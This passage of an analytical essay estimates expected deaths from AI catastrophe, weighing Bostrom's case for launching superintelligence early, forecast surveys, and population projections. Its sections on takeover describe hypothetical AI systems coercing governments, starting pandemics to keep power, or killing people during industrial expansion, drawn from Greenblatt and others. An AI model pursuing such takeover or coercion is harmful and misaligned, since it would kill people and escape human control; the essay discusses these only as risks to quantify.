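One of the mathematician Olle Häggström's main objections is that nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's omission of consent shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that an ordinary person would consider even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster too high for a chance to live to 1,000.

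Häggström is guessing about public opinion, but the people who build AI may well accept more risk than most people would. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, quotes Jones saying this about entrepreneurs. Jones also suggests that people in poor countries may accept more risk than people in rich ones, because higher incomes would improve their lives more. A vote might therefore favour more caution or less.

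Readers also objected that people care about more than their own lifespan, and want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their parents'. He says the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis that includes future generations. He has postponed that analysis and may never write it.

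This omission has a large effect on the results. One reader tested it by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone who cares only about their own lifespan should launch after nearly 9 years, when the risk is 32%, and would live another 774 years on average. Accepting 10% less, about 697 years, allows a wait of nearly 22 years and halves the risk to 16%.

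The same reader pointed out that the model doesn't distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom answered that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people at random may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and that the killing would make the lives of survivors and victims extremely unequal.

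He also said that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he doesn't endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated moral view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Häggström considers such disclaimers too convenient, because Bostrom can defend the paper as a theoretical exercise while policymakers take it as advice to hurry. Readers seem to remember the advice more than the disclaimers. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed the summary in his newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Häggström feared that Amodei, too, would treat the paper as encouragement, but by September Amodei was calling for slower progress.

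### Accepting a 1% risk every year

One critic rounded the death count up to a rule that people should slow AI down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. The critic argued that anyone who followed this rule consistently would accept at least a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress. Over a century, the risks would add up to:

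1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A defender of the rule replied that launching superintelligence is probably a single gamble, because someone who wants people alive today to reach the age of 1,000 has no reason to keep risking everyone's life after the first success.

The death count supports this reply as long as AI delivers what its supporters hope for. If superintelligence lowered the yearly death rate to 0.07%, another year of delay would mean about a tenth as many deaths as it does now, and the same reasoning would rule out almost any further gamble. But if each new system cured a few more diseases but didn't prevent most deaths, and also added a new risk of extinction, the total risk would keep growing and the critic's warning of 63% would be reasonable.

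Someone who accepts the rule can still support some slowdowns. The defender thought the risk was high enough, and safety work useful enough, to justify delaying AI far beyond human ability by about ten years. During that time, people could use weaker AI, under close control, for research and medicine. The defender saw only about a 7% chance that the world would respond as strongly as the rule requires.

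### Safety work that causes no delay

Bostrom's argument is about what people lose by waiting, so it doesn't count against safety work that lowers the risk without postponing the launch. His assumptions also make such work more valuable. If people have 40 years left whether or not superintelligence arrives, removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds 0.4 years to the average person's life expectancy. If a safe launch would give them 1,400 years, the same reduction adds 14 years.

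Researchers can do much of the work on AI safety while companies continue to develop AI, for example by studying why current systems pursue unintended goals or by designing better tests. But a company that must pass a safety test may release its system later, and one that moves its best engineers to safety work may develop new systems more slowly.

Counting deaths gives a rough limit on how long a project can delay superintelligence before the delay causes more deaths than the project prevents. At the rate Lifland assumed, $3 billion of safety work saves an expected 8.2 million people. If superintelligence would end all deaths, a 48-day delay would cancel that benefit. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even delay would be about 16 months.

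## How many living people an AI catastrophe would kill, and when

Lifland's calculation, like most other counts of expected deaths from AI, assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today. The number would be lower if some people survived, or if the catastrophe came after many people alive today had died of other causes.

### Losing power without dying

Many published probabilities are for something broader than extinction. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. None of the six steps in his argument requires a particular number of deaths, and he gives a 95% probability to the last step, that permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe.

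Some philosophers are less sure about that last step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, people might lose control of civilisation's direction and still live long, comfortable lives.

The polls of AI researchers have the same ambiguity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives three versions of the question, none of which separates extinction from disempowerment. One is about AI advances in general, one is about people's inability to control advanced AI, and one adds a limit of 100 years. If a researcher who answers 10% means a 4% chance of extinction and a 6% chance of a takeover that kills nobody, the expected deaths are 328 million instead of the 820 million for a 10% chance of extinction.

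In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of people who work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and considered disempowerment a much greater concern, though not necessarily bad for the future. A death count gives disempowerment no weight, even if the survivors live in misery.

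The 2022 tournament forecasts and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade don't need this correction, because they give the probability of extinction itself.

### The cost of sparing people

If AI systems with goals of their own seize all power, some people might survive because keeping them alive would take almost none of the systems' resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems expanding industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans for cooling or take the Earth apart for materials, which would kill everyone. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that the systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach as a result. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore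 be enough for the systems to spare people.

He suggests that the systems might pick up such a preference in training, or might expect to meet aliens who would reward them for keeping humans alive. He thinks there is about an 85% chance of at least a slight preference, and about a 70% chance that it exists and is enough to protect people from industrial expansion. The preference could fail to protect people if the systems were impatient, were racing one another, or never got around to acting on it.

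Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, reply that an AI would spare people only if it valued that outcome more than anything else it could do with the same energy. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that keeping 8 billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, a trivial amount for a system that can harvest the energy of stars. But most people don't give the nearest anthill the tiny amount of sugar it would need to thrive, because they don't care about ants. They add that collecting most of the Sun's light would leave the Earth dark unless the AI took steps to prevent it.

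Both sides agree that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. They disagree about how likely complete indifference is, and neither has much evidence. One reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. On that view, at least 85% of people would die in expectation.

### Deaths in the struggle for power

An AI's slight preference for human survival protects people much less if killing them would help it win. An AI that is only somewhat more capable than its opponents might carry out threats to make governments back down, or start a pandemic because it can't otherwise be sure of keeping power. Several AI systems at war with one another might destroy the conditions people need to live, because gaining even a few days on a rival could decide the war. In an earlier online debate, one participant considered this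 the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

An AI might also have reasons not to kill people early. A post by AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone might doom itself, because it would still need skills that only people have. It could try to persuade or coerce the right specialists, but they are spread across the world and it would need all of them to cooperate. The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, and only until machines can do the same work, so it is a better reason to think deaths might come later than to think they wouldn't come at all.

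Greenblatt puts rough numbers on each cause of death. He gives industrial expansion a 15% chance of causing extinction and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. If it doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants people dead. Altogether he puts extinction at about 25%, and if people avoid it, he expects about 35% of them to die:

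share killed = 25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, though he warns that the topic is very speculative and that he put little effort into his notes. He counts extinction if it comes within 300 years of the takeover but gives no period for the 50%, and a slow decline would kill fewer of today's people. He also counts changing someone's personality against their will as death if it leaves them a very different person, so his total may include people who are still physically alive.

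### Nearly everyone or almost nobody

Greenblatt's 50% is an average, and some people think a death toll anywhere near it is unlikely. One reader expected that people would fight back and either defeat the AI early or see their armies, hospitals and power grids collapse, leaving nothing to prevent a massacre. The reader compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share.

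This reader gave the following probabilities for superintelligence in general, whether or not it takes over:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny number of people kept alive under total control | 29% |
| Deaths of between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Deaths of less than 1% of people | 63% |

The reader concluded that about 89% of people would die in a takeover, apparently by counting only the first two rows as takeovers. If half the people die in the second row, the average share killed across those two rows is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. But the last row could include takeovers in which almost everyone survives. If these make up 10 of its 63 percentage points, the average share killed in a takeover drops to 70%.

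Expected deaths depend only on the average number of people killed. A takeover that always kills half of humanity and one equally likely to kill everyone or nobody both give 4.1 billion expected deaths. With a 10% chance of takeover, Greenblatt's estimate that about 50% of people would die gives about 410 million expected deaths, and the reader's 89% gives 730 million. Greenblatt thinks a difference of this size shouldn't change most people's decisions much. It is smaller than the disagreement over how likely a takeover is.

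### Disasters that kill fewer people

AI could also cause disasters without taking over, and a count limited to extinction leaves out their victims. The available forecasts are hard to convert into deaths because they combine deaths with other losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts, run by MIT researchers, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a stock market crash that killed no one could qualify.

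The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that a less severe AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage, will happen by 2050. An event that kills 50 people barely changes a total of hundreds of millions of expected deaths. Even if an AI disaster killed a million people every decade, the average would be 100,000 deaths a year, somewhat more than measles causes now.

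Disasters that kill hundreds of millions add more to expected deaths. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. If the other nine percentage points represent disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, they add at least 74 million expected deaths to the 246 million from extinction.

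### A death toll borrowed from wars

A calculation on an online forum gives much more weight to smaller disasters. One writer thought a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be acceptable for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series, and guessed that GPT-5's risk was about that high. Another participant multiplied that probability by 8 billion people and got 800,000 expected deaths. A third replied that the total should be 67.6 million, because a technology that might kill everyone might also kill smaller numbers of people.

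The third participant assumed that deaths from AI follow a Pareto distribution, a curve on which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. Its steepness depends on a number called the tail index, and the participant used 1.6, a value taken from deaths in wars:

chance of more than x deaths = (minimum ÷ x)^1.6

With this index, a disaster ten times as deadly is about 40 times less likely. Setting the chance of 8 billion deaths to 1 in 10,000 gives the minimum:

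minimum = 8 billion × 0.0001^(1 ÷ 1.6) = 25.3 million deaths

The average of this Pareto distribution is its minimum multiplied by 1.6 ÷ 0.6, or about 67.6 million deaths. Disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity account for roughly nine tenths of that average.

This curve puts the chance of more than 25.3 million deaths at 100%, so the calculation wrongly assumes that GPT-5 would certainly kill at least that many people. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it has not caused deaths on that scale. Anyone who gave extinction a 1 in 10,000 chance would have expected this outcome, but the curve gives it a probability of zero.

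The assumption comes from the war data, which include only wars that happened, so the curve describes how deadly a war is once it has begun. An AI model might cause no disaster, so the calculation needs a separate probability that one occurs. But adding that probability also lowers the chance of extinction below 1 in 10,000. Anyone who thinks 25 million deaths are less than certain therefore has to give up either the 1 in 10,000 estimate or the steepness of the war curve.

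Forecasts suggest giving up the steepness. By the war curve, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity should be 40 times as likely as extinction. The experts' medians in the tournament make it only four times as likely, 12% against 3%, and the superforecasters' make it about six times, 2.1% against 0.38%. These ratios imply tail indices of about 0.6 and 0.75. If deaths can't exceed 8 billion, the average for a tail index below 1 is approximately:

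expected deaths = chance of extinction × 8 billion ÷ (1 − tail index)

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, this gives about 2 million expected deaths for the experts' index and about 3.2 million for the superforecasters'. These figures are rough because they apply a ratio between two median forecasts to disasters of every size. Still, the participant was right that 800,000 leaves out some expected deaths, but wrong about how many. The participant thought the true curve would fall even faster than the war curve at very high death tolls, whereas both groups of forecasters expected it to fall more slowly.

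Wars are also a doubtful guide to how many people an AI catastrophe would kill, because they usually end when one side gives in, and no past war involved weapons that could kill everyone. An AI that no longer needed people would have less reason to stop.

### How many of today's people will still be alive

To find how many of today's people will be alive at a given date, take the projected population and subtract everyone born since 2026.

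According to the Population Institute (2025), the United Nations' central projection is 8.5 billion people in 2030 and 9.6 billion in 2050, which implies about 9.5 billion in 2046. Figures in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* imply about 134 million births a year. At that rate, 2.7 billion people will be born in the next 20 years, and about 2.6 billion of them will be alive in 2046. The other 6.9 billion people alive in 2046 will be people who are alive today.

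Everyone alive today who survives to 2076 will be at least 50, so it is easier to count survivors for that year by age. The United Nations expects 2.2 billion people aged 65 or older in the late 2070s. Of the roughly 2.1 billion people born in the 15 years before 2026, about 1.8 billion should still be alive, for a total of 4 billion. By 2100 the survivors will be at least 74. If death rates keep falling about as fast as the United Nations projects, there will be about 1.5 billion of them, most of whom are children now.

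Adding up the survivors in every later year, and dividing by the number alive at the start, gives the average time they have left:

| Year | People from today's population still alive | Share of today's population | Average years left | Total years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.2 billion | 100% | 48 | 394 billion |
| 2046 | 6.9 billion | 84% | 35 | 242 billion |
| 2056 | 6.0 billion | 73% | 30 | 180 billion |
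| 2076 | 4.0 billion | 49% | 20 | 80 billion |
| 2100 | 1.5 billion | 18% | 10 | 15 billion |

These figures are approximate, and the last row is the least certain because it depends on death rates among very old people 75 years from now. All the figures assume that AI doesn't lengthen lives before the catastrophe.

A little over a quarter of the people alive today will have died by 2055, and about half by 2075. A table that a forum user got from ChatGPT puts these shares at 49% and 86%, which is much too high. For 49% to die within 30 years, an average of about 134 million of today's people would have to die each year, more than twice the current number of deaths. Age projections also imply fewer deaths. Inter Press Service gives a projected median age of about 36 in 2050, so half of that year's 9.6 billion people will be older than 36. All of those 4.8 billion are alive now, and so is everyone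 who will be between 24 and 36.

The user used the table to argue for hurrying, writing that if advanced AI takes more than 50 years, most people now alive will die of ageing before it arrives. This is barely true on the corrected figures.

### Why people have more than 40 years left

People worldwide have an estimated 48 years left to live on average. A common shortcut, life expectancy at birth minus average age, gives a less accurate figure of about 40 years (73.3 − 33), the same as Bostrom assumes. Lewis's 32.5 years comes from the same subtraction with older numbers.

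Life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, but anyone who has reached 33 is no longer at risk of dying in childhood. Suppose that 10 of every 100 babies die at birth and the other 90 live to exactly 80. Life expectancy at birth is then 72, so the shortcut of subtracting age from it gives a 40-year-old 32 more years, when every 40-year-old actually has 40. The shortcut even gives a negative number for people older than the life expectancy, although they will live a little longer.

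Death rates are also falling. The 73.3 years is how long a baby would live on average if 2024's death rates never changed. The United Nations expects life expectancy at birth to reach 77.4 years by 2054, and people alive now will benefit from much of that improvement.

### What the date does to the estimate

Timing makes almost no difference to an estimate like Hubinger's, because about 96% of people alive today will still be alive at a random moment in the next ten years. It matters a lot for a risk spread evenly over the next century. People alive today have an average of 48 years left, so about 48% of them will be alive at a random moment in the next 100 years. A 10% chance of extinction then means about 390 million expected deaths among them, compared with 820 million if they were all still alive.

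Real forecasts fall between these cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimates that, if AI progress is rapid, half of the century's risk comes before 2050. On that schedule, an average of about 5.8 billion of the people alive today, or 70%, would still be living when the catastrophe occurred.

AI researchers' own forecasts are much less consistent. Portfolio reports that they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Yet when AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. About 7.2 billion of the people alive today should still be alive in 2042 and only about 1.6 billion in 2098, so the wording of the question changes the possible death toll more than fourfold.

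Counting only people alive today leaves out anyone born between now and the catastrophe. If it happened in 2056, about 9.9 billion people would be alive, 3.9 billion of them born after 2026. Under the strictest person-affecting view, the deaths of those 3.9 billion don't count today. Many people who doubt that creating happy lives is valuable would still object to killing someone who exists by then. On their view, the death toll should include everyone alive at the time and leave out only the children the victims would have had. Counted this way, the toll is higher the later the catastrophe happens, until the 2080s, when the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion.

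### A 10% risk with fewer victims and a later date

Take a 10% chance of an AI takeover. Suppose that it would kill half of the people alive when it happens, as Greenblatt guesses, and that it would come in 2056. If people of every age are equally likely to die, the expected losses among today's population are:

deaths = 10% × 50% × 6.0 billion = 300 million

life-years = 300 million × 30 = 9 billion

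| Assumption | Expected deaths | Expected life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies now | 820 million | 39 billion |
| Half of people die now | 410 million | 20 billion |
| Half of people die in 2056 | 300 million | 9 billion |

Together, the two changes reduce expected deaths by 63% and expected life-years lost by 77%. Life-years lost fall further because the victims in 2056 would be older. Including people born after 2026 raises expected deaths to about 495 million.
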